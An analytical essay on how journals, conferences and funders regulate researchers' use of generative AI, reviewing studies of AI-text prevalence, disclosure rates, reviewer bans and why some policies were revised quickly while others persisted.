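Ganjavi and colleagues thought the variety of rules harmed authors and compared it to the Tower of Babel. Authors had to work out which rules applied, sometimes from two conflicting pages, and might break one without knowing it. The researchers also worried that constant revisions and contradictions would make the rules less effective. They hoped CANGARU, a project to write guidelines on AI use for all disciplines, would produce a common standard. Three of them had already called for such guidelines in *Nature*, so they had some stake in showing that the existing rules were inadequate, although this doesn't affect their counts.

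Some differences between journals' rules burden authors more than others. Authors often submit a rejected paper to another journal. If the next journal requires the disclosure in the methods section instead of the acknowledgements, they can move it in a minute. If it requires the full prompts, as *Science* did from November 2023, authors who did not save them cannot comply. If it refuses AI-made figures, authors have to redraw them or try another journal. Researchers who do not yet know where a paper will end up have to keep the records that the strictest likely journal would require.

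The case for variety is that nobody knew in January 2023 which rules would work. *Science* and ICML chose strict rules that affected only their own authors. If every journal had adopted the *Science* ban through a common standard, a committee would have had to agree to undo it. Instead, the editors of *Science* could watch what happened elsewhere and change their own rule.

But the variety of rules made a poor experiment, because journals chose their own rules and also differ in their subjects, their authors and how carefully their editors read. If authors disclosed AI use more often at one journal than another, it would be hard to tell whether the rule was the reason. ICML's 2026 comparison of its two reviewing policies was much more informative because the chairs used random assignment.

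It would be sensible to standardise the parts of the rules where variation has no obvious benefit, such as the four places for a disclosure and the five verbs for the duty to make one. Yin and colleagues suggest that journals ask in their submission systems whether authors used AI and for what purposes. If journals agreed on the questions, authors could keep one record and reuse it after a rejection, and each journal could still set its own limits on using AI for drafting or figures. The answers would also be comparable across journals, so researchers could study how authors respond to different limits, which is difficult while disclosures are scattered across methods sections, acknowledgements and cover letters.

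## Did the rules change what researchers did?

By 2024 most leading journals let authors write with AI if they disclosed it. These rules seem to have done little to slow the growth of AI-written text, and very few journal authors disclosed using AI. Authors disclosed far more often at two computer science conferences, which gave them a set place to do it. Strict bans changed some people's behaviour, but many others ignored them.

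### Journals with and without a policy

He and Bu (2025) carried out the largest study of the question, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in February 2026. They examined 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields in a standard citation ranking, and 5.2 million papers those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025.

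In January 2025 they searched each journal's website for rules on authors' use of AI in writing:

- 3,556 journals allowed it but required disclosure.
- 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find.
- 27 prohibited it.
- Two allowed it and did not require disclosure. One of them, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, explained that its office could not screen for AI use consistently.

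About 70% of the journals had a policy. From 2023 the estimated share of AI text in abstracts rose steeply whether or not a journal had one. It grew by an average of about 4% a month at journals with a policy and 6% at those without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.72). Growth was fastest in the physical sciences, in open-access journals and among authors in countries where English is not the main language. In each of these groups, too, journals with and without policies followed similar trends.

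### How to estimate the share of AI text

LLMs overuse certain words, and these words became more common in a large collection of papers. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) found that "underscore" appeared 24 times as often in engineering abstracts from 2023–2025 as its earlier trend implied.

He and Bu used a method that its developers first applied to conference reviews, in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, adapted it to papers. It works as follows:

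1. Researchers take papers from before ChatGPT's release and count how many sentences contain each word.
2. They have an LLM reduce paragraphs from those papers to outlines, then write new paragraphs from the outlines. They count the words again. Because the content is nearly the same, differences in the counts come mostly from the LLM's style.
3. They treat new papers as a mixture of the two kinds of text. If α is the share of AI text, the expected frequency of each word is (1 − α) × its human frequency + α × its AI frequency.
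4. They choose the α that makes the words in the new papers most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

A made-up example with one word shows how this works. Suppose that "pivotal" occurs in 10 of every 10,000 human sentences and 110 of every 10,000 AI sentences. In new papers, researchers find it in 27 of every 10,000. They then solve:

27 = (1 − α) × 10 + α × 110

This gives 27 = 10 + 100α, so α is 0.17, and the best estimate is that 17% of the sentences are AI text.

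An estimate based on one word is unreliable. If chance had put "pivotal" in five more or five fewer of the 10,000 sentences, the estimate would have been 22% or 12%. Researchers therefore combine many words. He and Bu used adjectives, and Liang and colleagues used the whole vocabulary. No single α will match every word's frequency exactly, so researchers calculate the value that fits all the words best.

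Liang and colleagues tested the method on their own mixtures, with AI shares from 0% to 25%, and every estimate was within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. For computer science abstracts on arXiv, they estimated an AI share of 2.4% in November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so that figure is probably almost all false alarms. By September 2024 the estimate was 22.5%, compared with 7.7% in mathematics.

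In another check, using an LLM only to proofread raised the estimate, α, by about one point, so α mostly reflects heavier rewriting.

The method becomes less reliable, however, as LLMs and their users change. Cokyasar found that use of "showcase" in engineering abstracts fell by 34% between the first and second halves of 2025, while use of "paradigm" rose by 78%. An estimate based on words common in an older model's output could miss text from a newer one.

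### What the 40-to-1 ratio means

He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%. In early 2023 the rate was only 0.01%. Two years later, in the first quarter of 2025, it had reached 0.43%, and the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times as high. The two figures imply that share:

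α ≈ 40 × 0.43% ≈ 17%

He and Bu explain the ratio as one disclosure for every 40 papers that show signs of AI use, as does Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). But in Liang and colleagues' version of the method, α is a share of sentences, while the disclosure rate is a share of papers. If AI wrote a third of the text in each paper whose authors used it, then 17% of the text would mean that about half of all papers contained AI writing, and the ratio would be about 120 to one. A share of half is plausible. Siler tracked 228 telltale words in 7.3 million articles from four publishers and estimated that 57% of the articles published in 2025 showed some LLM influence, up from 12% in 2023.

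Neither ratio measures how many people broke a rule, because three in ten of the journals had no policy and some others did not require authors to disclose copy-editing.

The 0.43% is also uncertain. He and Bu obtained only 4,513 full texts from 2025, so it represents at most 19 papers. Open-access papers were much easier to download, so two-thirds of their full texts came from journals that are almost entirely open access, compared with only about a quarter of the papers in their wider dataset.

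Cokyasar avoided much of this problem by drawing a random sample of 12,866 articles from engineering journals, including subscription articles, and weighting it to represent the whole field. In the weighted sample, 1.1% of articles disclosed AI writing help in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Of the 98 articles with a disclosure in 2025, 79 came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. The rate was 7.0% at Elsevier and 1.3% at all other publishers combined. Cokyasar thinks He and Bu's figure is lower largely because they had so few subscription articles, including Elsevier's.

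### What the comparison of journals cannot show

He and Bu concluded that the policies had not slowed the spread of AI writing. That seems right, but it is weaker evidence of failure than their title suggests, because almost none of the policies aimed to slow it. Of the 3,585 journals with a policy, all but 29 allowed AI use and required disclosure. Even if every author had followed the rules, AI text could have grown equally fast in journals with and without a policy. The 27 journals with bans were too few to analyse separately, so He and Bu counted them with the rest.

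He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. A journal that wrote its rule in December 2024 counted as having one throughout 2023, which would hide part of any effect. The comparison group changed too. When He and Bu checked again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Papers take months to go through review, so even an effective rule would show up late.

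Comparing journals with and without AI policies also cannot reveal a policy's effect on papers in both groups. Many researchers draft a paper before deciding where to send it, and send it elsewhere if the first journal rejects it. If a well-known policy such as *Nature*'s changed how researchers thought about AI, it would also have changed their papers in journals without a policy.

He and Bu point out that they could not distinguish polishing from ghostwriting. A chatbot can produce the same text by rewriting an author's clumsy paragraph or by writing the paragraph from a few notes. Their figures therefore cannot show whether authors obeyed rules like Elsevier's, which allowed AI only to improve language and readability.

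### Whether bans worked better

Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran AI-detection software on submissions to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) and on the reviews of those submissions. The journals prohibited reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. The number of flagged reviews fell that quarter, then started rising again. In 2024 the software flagged 4.8% of reviews.

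ICML's 2026 experiment is better evidence because ICML randomly assigned reviewers to work under the ban. The ban made human-written reviews somewhat more common, even though many reviewers broke it.

Authors have also ignored strict rules. In 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track screened submissions with Pangram's detection software to check compliance with the track's AI policy. They decided to desk-reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total. Another 123 risked the same outcome unless their authors provided evidence of substantial human engagement.

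Bans appear to have a modest effect, which may fade when nobody enforces them. But detectors can make mistakes, and the NeurIPS organisers could not see how authors would have behaved without the policy.

### Why conferences had so many more disclosures

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had AI disclosure policies. They then used an LLM to search for disclosure statements in papers from two of the conferences, and found them in 40% of accepted papers at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, and 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026.

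Medical journals that ask every author about AI have had much lower rates. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of manuscripts sent to 13 JAMA Network journals, with the monthly rate rising from 1.6% to 4.2%. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found a rate of 5.7% at 49 BMJ Group journals.

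| Papers | Period | How authors disclosed | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals, mostly open access (He and Bu) | 2023 to mid-2025 | Varied by journal | 0.1% |
| Articles in engineering journals (Cokyasar) | 2025 | Varied by journal | 3.7% |
| Elsevier articles in the same sample (Cokyasar) | 2025 | Separate declaration | 7.0% |
| JAMA Network submissions (Perlis and colleagues) | September 2023 to May 2025 | Compulsory question | 2.7% |
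| BMJ Group submissions (AlFayyad and colleagues) | April to November 2024 | Compulsory question | 5.7% |
| EMNLP accepted papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 2025 | Main text or submission checklist | 40% |
| ICLR submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 2026 conference | Separate section of the paper | 64% |

Computer scientists probably disclose AI use more often partly because they use it more and are less embarrassed about it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers posted on arXiv in February 2024 and found only two that disclosed AI use. Computer scientists seem to have become much more open between then and late 2025, or to disclose more when a conference asks them to.

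The difference between Elsevier and other publishers suggests that asking authors about AI use increases disclosure. But a compulsory question isn't enough, given the low disclosure rates at the JAMA Network and the BMJ Group. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their work, and suspect under-reporting. The AACR also required disclosure, and its software flagged AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of AACR authors disclosed AI use.

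ICLR's rule was also unusually broad and carried a penalty. Authors had to disclose any use of an LLM, even the light editing that many journals exempt. The conference's code of ethics already allowed its organisers to punish violations, and in November 2025 ICLR confirmed that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. Authors had already submitted their papers by then, so the announcement cannot explain the 64%, but the earlier policy may have encouraged them to disclose to be safe.

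Disclosure at ICLR may have been more common than AI text that software could detect. Plagiarism Today reported that Pangram classed 61% of the submissions as mostly or entirely human-written and only 9% as more than half AI-written. Many authors who disclosed AI use had apparently used it lightly. In journals, by contrast, detectable AI text was more common than disclosure. Nobody has checked, however, whether the 9% of ICLR submissions were among those with disclosures.

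### What authors disclosed

Most of the conference statements concerned uses that readers care little about. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate from 1 to 5 how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 tasks. Creating synthetic datasets scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability was among the five tasks that scored below 2.5. The respondents thought disclosure more necessary when AI did most of the work and the human checked it loosely.

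Editing appeared in 96.5% of the ICLR statements and 81.4% of those at EMNLP, while synthetic data appeared in only about 2% at each conference. This does not prove that authors hid the more important uses, because far more people polish text with AI than generate data with it.

The statements also left out information that readers wanted. In the survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements. Some authors seem to have treated the requirement as a formality. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common, and Pangram's software classified it as AI-generated. The statement included everything the survey respondents had asked for, but it probably did not describe any of the 95 papers accurately.

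### AI in grant applications

Researchers know less about grants, because funders keep unsuccessful applications secret. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained every proposal, funded or not, that two large American universities had submitted to NIH and NSF with start dates from 2021 to 2025. They also collected the public abstracts of all awards the two agencies made in the same period.

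Estimates from the mixture method showed that AI text rose sharply from 2023 in both proposals and awards, and was somewhat less common at NIH than at NSF. Applicants seemed to fall into two groups, one whose abstracts showed almost no AI text and one whose abstracts contained an estimated 10% to 15%.

They then compared proposals by the same researcher, to avoid confusing AI use with differences in talent or experience. At NIH, a proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use was about four percentage points more likely to win funding than one at the 25th. They found no significant link at NSF.

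Proposals with more AI text also resembled recently funded ones more closely. Qian and colleagues measured how far each abstract was in meaning from those the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts by that distance. Awards with high AI use ranked about five percentile points lower than those with low use at NSF, and four points lower at NIH. To test whether AI style alone could explain this, they had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021, and the distances barely changed. The ideas themselves therefore seem to have been more conventional. This fits NIH's worry that applications written largely by AI would not contain the applicants' own original ideas.

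NIH awards with more AI text also produced about 5% more publications in their first year or two, but not significantly more papers that were highly cited.

None of this shows that AI caused the success. Applicants may have used AI most on proposals that they had already improved after a rejection. Abstracts are short, so estimates of AI use in a single application are rough. The researchers had proposals from only two universities, and even the heavier users' abstracts showed modest amounts of AI text, so the findings may not apply to applications that AI mostly wrote. The results also don't measure the effect of NIH's rule against applications "substantially developed by AI", which applied only to deadlines from 25 September 2025.

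The rise came later in Japan. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, studied about 12,000 projects a year in a category of small government grants open to researchers in almost any field. They trained a program to distinguish human abstracts of projects funded before ChatGPT from AI versions of the same abstracts. The program wrongly flagged 278 of 49,683 human abstracts in tests, or about 0.6%. The share of abstracts it classed as AI-generated started to grow in the 2025 fiscal year and reached about 20% in 2026.

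That figure is not comparable with the American ones because Koshiba and Ida-Kimura classified each abstract as a whole, while Qian and colleagues estimated the share of AI sentences. The program was trained only on texts that were entirely human or entirely AI, so it is unclear how it classified abstracts that applicants wrote and then polished with AI. Because the Japanese data cover only funded projects, they cannot show whether AI use helped applicants win funding.

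### Why authors stay silent

He and Bu suggest that some authors do not know the rules or are unsure which uses of AI they cover. Publishers' exemption for copy-editing makes this easy to believe. Glynn, who collected the 768 examples of apparently undeclared AI text, told Bradford of *The Scientist* that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends.

Fear of being judged is another reason researchers don't disclose AI use. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, describe research in which people rated employees who used AI help as less competent and less motivated than those who had help from a person. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that a bare statement of AI use encourages readers to think less of the researcher before they can see how the researcher checked the output.

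The evidence on readers' reactions is mixed, however. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment in which readers rated abstracts clearest when these were described as written by a human and edited by an LLM. Text that AI wrote received the lowest ratings for quality and trust. Readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text had come from. Fear of disclosing AI use may therefore be exaggerated for polishing, but it is probably justified for text that AI wrote.

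Authors also forget what AI contributed. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people came up with ideas and wrote, sometimes with AI help. A week later, many could not correctly say which ideas and sentences were their own. An author who finishes a paper after a year of work would presumably do worse. Some people also feel guilty about using AI for work they think they should do themselves, which makes them less willing to report it.

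These reasons would matter less if authors took a risk by not disclosing AI use. At present, they will almost certainly not be questioned if they leave it out, and disclosing it may make reviewers more sceptical.

### What disclosure rules still do

He and Bu note that disclosure has risen slowly and suggest that the rules may be leading some authors who use AI to declare it. However, their data do not show that the rules caused the increase. Two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals with a policy, which is about what one would expect if the policies had no effect, since 70% of journals have one. Elsevier's higher disclosure rate is stronger evidence, because it suggests that a publisher can get more disclosures by giving authors a place to make them and wording to use.

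Better forms can also improve authors' disclosure statements. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form, DAISY, that asks authors about each stage of their research and drafts a statement from the answers. When 31 academics tried it, the statements were longer and more complete than those they wrote unaided, and the academics felt no less comfortable with them. The researchers did not test whether the form would persuade more people to disclose AI use.

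Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosure can also protect authors, because someone wrongly accused of breaking the rules on the basis of a detector's result can refer to a statement made before the accusation. They also note that disclosing the use of AI for translation may reveal to reviewers that English is not an author's first language, and suggest that conferences hide such statements until the review is over.

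Their main proposal is to require disclosure only for the tasks that researchers care about most, such as proposing hypotheses and generating synthetic data, and to make it optional for polishing. Glynn advises the opposite, ending exemptions for light editing. Glynn is right that authors can abuse an exemption, but a rule that covers everything produces thousands of statements about grammar, and readers will struggle to find the few that affect how far they should trust a result. Requiring statements only for tasks that affect the findings would probably be more useful, if the journal lists those tasks and asks about each one.

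## Why were some rules revised within months and others left for years?

Authors and reviewers ignored many of the first rules on AI, but some institutions changed their rules much sooner than others. The ERC withdrew a rule after 13 days, while NIH has kept one for more than three years.

| Rule | Dates | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC: longer waits for rejected applicants | 16 to 29 April 2026 | 13 days | An open letter from scientists |
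| *Science*: ban on AI-written text | January to November 2023 | About ten months | The editors' change of mind, after medical editors' bodies had revised their guidance |
| ICML: rules on LLMs | One conference at a time | One year each | The next year's rules |
| UK funders: joint statement | September 2023 to June 2026 | 33 months | A revision by the group |
| NIH: ban on reviewers' use of AI | Since June 2023 | 41 months so far | Nothing; NIH repeated the ban in May 2026 |

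### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the tendency of rules to change more slowly than technology the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, an American law professor, gave two causes in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that many laws were written as if technology stood still, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower.

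Journals and conferences can change their policies without a legislature, and they reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, consider this faster than any earlier change of governance in academic publishing. Rules fell behind the technology later, when institutions had to revise them. For example, NIH banned reviewers from using AI when the best-known chatbots were public tools, and kept the ban after private tools became easy to find.

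David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why acting early is also difficult, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

Journals could never control how the technology developed, but the dilemma also applies to researchers' habits. In January 2023, few researchers relied on chatbots, and ICML's chairs admitted that they had not had time to study the effects. By late 2025, the chairs could survey their reviewers, but many reviewers already relied on LLMs as a writing aid.

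Collingridge advised people to worry less about predicting effects and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. ICML's chairs made such a decision in 2023 when they limited their rule to one year.

### Four explanations for the differences

The rule-maker's schedule explains some of the difference. ICML's rules change often because the conference has new chairs and a new call for papers every year, so keeping an old rule also takes a decision. The ERC also plans its calls a year at a time, which let it restore the old waiting periods for 2027 and leave 2028 open. But NIH runs several rounds of review a year and has kept its ban through all of them. Editors can also act without a deadline, as *Science* did. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) revised rules that the *American Journal of Political Science* had introduced the year before.

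Rules with more legal force did not consistently last longer. NIH's ban has lasted longest and has the most law behind it, since reviewers sign a certification and can be prosecuted for a false statement. But the law does not stop NIH from moving quickly. It announced its cap on applications only ten weeks before applying it. *Science* wrote its ban into the licence that authors sign and dropped it in ten months, whereas the UK statement lasted almost two years longer with no legal force of its own. The DFG's reviewers also have a duty of confidentiality, but the DFG replaced its ban after 30 months.

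How quickly a rule was revised may depend more on how many people had to agree than on its legal form. *Science* needed its own editors to agree, while the UK statement had eight signatories. The number of people does not explain NIH, which is a single agency.

Institutions have a reason to fix bad rules when they have to deal with the consequences themselves. arXiv's moderators had to handle the flood of AI-assisted papers, and arXiv tightened its rules four times between late 2025 and October 2026. Its counterparts in biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, have had less trouble. openRxiv, which runs them, reported in *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) that AI-assisted submissions had increased but were not yet the "deluge" seen elsewhere. It was still consulting its boards, a working group and researchers.

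PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints, also changed its policy because of problems its staff were seeing. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) describes reviews that seemed AI-written but did not declare AI use, and reviewers who declared their AI use properly but published many reviews very quickly.

NIH has reason to keep its ban, because reviewers are the ones who lose time under it, while NIH would be blamed for a leak. The UK funders' revision also suited them, because it gave their own staff more freedom to use AI than it gave reviewers. The ERC is the clearest case against the idea that organisations revise rules when it suits them. It announced longer waits because its panels had too much to read, then dropped them while the panels were still overloaded.

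Organised protest almost completely explains the ERC's reversal, but it explains no other revision. Complaints on Twitter led ICML to clarify its 2023 ban but not to repeal it. The scientists who organised a letter before NIH's ban wanted the agency to restrict AI.

Reviewers who disliked NIH's ban had less reason to organise than applicants who disliked the ERC's waiting periods, because a reviewer can use a chatbot at home with little risk. An applicant cannot get round a waiting period, since the ERC knows who applied and when. If people seldom campaign against rules they can quietly break, the rules that are hardest to enforce may also stay in place longest.

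### What PLOS changed in 2026

The largest of PLOS's 16 journals, *PLOS ONE*, published about 18,300 articles in 2025. Under PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice*, as it stood in May 2026, authors had to report every contribution AI made to a study or an article's contents. They had to name the tool, describe how they had used it and checked its output, and state which parts of the work it had affected.

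PLOS has since narrowed that duty. The right-hand column below is based on two guides from Manusights, *PLOS ONE's AI Policy* and *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*. Manusights sells manuscript checks to authors.

| Point | May 2026 | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the language | Disclosure, with no exemption | No disclosure |
| Translating the manuscript | Disclosure, with no exemption | Disclosure recommended but not required |
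| Generating or revising content | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Figures | General disclosure rule | Allowed if they do not misrepresent primary data, with disclosure in the legend |
| Reviewers' own comments | Any AI use disclosed | Copy-editing and translation allowed, with disclosure |
| What reviewers may not upload | Submissions | Submissions, summaries of them, and comments that reveal unpublished content |
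| Responsibility for the content | The authors | The authors |

PLOS promises that disclosing AI use will not count against a paper, according to Manusights, and says it may use detection tools in its checks.

The staff editors of *PLOS Medicine* explained the update in an editorial on 2 December. In *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, Routledge (2026) noted that researchers increasingly use AI in research, writing and peer review, and aimed to give them more context and clarify what to disclose. Castellacci and colleagues cite a survey of 6,215 researchers in which 85% wanted regulatory guidance on AI and 70% named legal uncertainty as the main barrier to using it.

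The old rule was also severe if editors took it literally. PLOS treated any breach as misrepresentation, for which it could reject or retract a paper and notify the authors' institutions. An author could therefore have faced these penalties for not disclosing that a chatbot had fixed the grammar.

*Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) had already made the case for an exemption. It lists three common arguments for disclosure: that it prevents researchers from taking credit for a machine's work, lets readers evaluate particular claims, and helps editors apply their own policies. The first two arguments have little force when a chatbot has only corrected the grammar. The third depends on what the policy requires, so it cannot justify the requirement.

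Under PLOS's new rule, authors may still struggle to tell which AI use they must disclose. They need not disclose rephrasing for clarity, but they must disclose AI use that "revises" content, and one rewritten sentence can be both. Many journals have this problem. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, argues that the criteria that separate grammar checks from editing that authors must disclose remain unclear. Matsubara adds that authors may fear a lower score whether they use AI or submit awkward English without it.

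Two weeks before the PLOS editorial, the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight* took the opposite approach. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI and JCI Insight*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced that every paper the journals publish must now include an explicit statement on AI. They assumed that many or most of their authors already used AI, and promised not to penalize them for it.

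PLOS, the *JCI* editors and Elsevier were all responding to the spread of AI. Zhang attributes Elsevier's 2026 revision to AI tools becoming part of everyday academic work. The *JCI* rule is easier to follow because authors don't have to decide whether their use counts. PLOS's rule produces fewer statements about grammar, which makes the important ones easier to notice. The spread of AI gave editors a reason to revise their rules, but not to prefer the *JCI* or PLOS revision over the other.

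### Principles, uses and tools

Rules on accountability have needed the least revision. Journals still refuse to list AI as an author for the reason they gave in early 2023, that it cannot be accountable for the work, even where they have rewritten related rules. In August 2026 the JAMA Network revised its advice on which uses of AI to disclose and how, but kept authors' responsibility for accuracy as a "foundational tenet", according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

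*Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, a survey of 32 orthopaedic and general biomedical journals, found that 97% of the 29 journals with a policy made people responsible for checking AI output. The policies differed much more on where authors should disclose AI use. Eleven named the methods section, four named a separate section, and others named the cover letter, several places or no place.

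Institutions have also kept their concern for confidentiality but revised some of the bans they wrote to protect it. The ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI into a new section in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, editors and reviewers should not upload manuscripts to AI systems "where confidentiality cannot be assured" unless the authors explicitly agree. The ICMJE can apply that condition to new private tools without revising the rule. The DFG had the same concern in 2023 but expressed it as a ban on generative models, which it had to rewrite once safe tools existed.

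The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* adopted a stricter rule in October 2026. Its policy, BJPS (2026), bars reviewers from ever sharing a manuscript with AI, "including Pangram", the detection program. The editors want to protect authors' confidentiality and anonymity, but the rule also covers a model running on a reviewer's own laptop, which threatens neither. The editors may have to settle that case later, although an offline model would be of limited use because they also bar reviewers from using AI to formulate a report.

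Disclosure rules show that a general principle can also become outdated. "Disclose any use of AI" names no tool, but it required more of authors each year as AI became part of ordinary writing. Springer Nature, *Science* and PLOS all eventually exempted language editing. Accountability rules did not become more demanding, because authors are equally responsible for a paper however much they use AI.

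Principles also don't tell people what to do in specific cases. NIH's phrase "substantially developed by AI" names no tool, and universities have had to guess what it means. PREreview deals with this by listing cases. Reviewers must declare AI that structures a whole review or helps them review many preprints rapidly, but not AI that occasionally polishes a few sentences. Sansing expects the policy to keep changing.

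The most durable arrangement is probably to state the principle in one place and list the uses of AI in another, so editors can revise the list without revisiting the principle. The ICMJE comes close to this by stating principles and telling each journal to write its own policy within them.

### Was it prudent to wait?

The editors of the *BJPS* argue that an overly restrictive policy is less risky than an overly permissive one while AI is changing quickly and philosophers have not agreed on its proper use. They expect to revise their policy as the technology or philosophers' views change. The same reasoning applies well to NIH's rule on uploads, because a reviewer cannot take back an application once a technology company has it, but loses only some time by working without AI.

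Editors risked less by changing rules on authors' writing early, because a journal that exempted copy-editing from disclosure and regretted it could withdraw the exemption for the next submission. By 2024 they could also see that few authors were disclosing any use of AI.

Critics of slow revision can point to how many people broke the rules before they were revised, but some people did follow them. In ICML's 2026 survey, most reviewers under the conservative policy did not report using an LLM.

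Castellacci and colleagues attribute low disclosure to incentives rather than slow rule-making. They cite evidence that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when its authors disclose AI help. Authors who disclose bear that penalty, while everyone benefits from honest records. On this account, even monthly revisions to journals' wording would not have produced many more disclosures.

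Their comparison with clinical trials gives some support for waiting. Researchers at first resisted registering their trials in advance because it seemed to imply that they could not be trusted. Over about a decade, registration became a sign of quality, largely because leading journals did more than wait. They required registration and displayed it, which gave researchers a reason to comply.

Castellacci and colleagues identify another drawback of banning reviewers from using AI. A reviewer who has used it cannot say so without admitting a violation, so the institution never learns how reviewers use AI or whether it makes their reviews worse. Castellacci and colleagues propose a statement in which reviewers would report separately whether they used AI to check language, search the literature, draft comments or assess technical validity. Editors could then compare the reviews and decide which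 uses to restrict.

By Collingridge's standard, this rule is better than a complete ban because it produces the evidence needed to correct it. NIH could adopt a similar rule for offline models and keep its ban on uploading applications to public tools.
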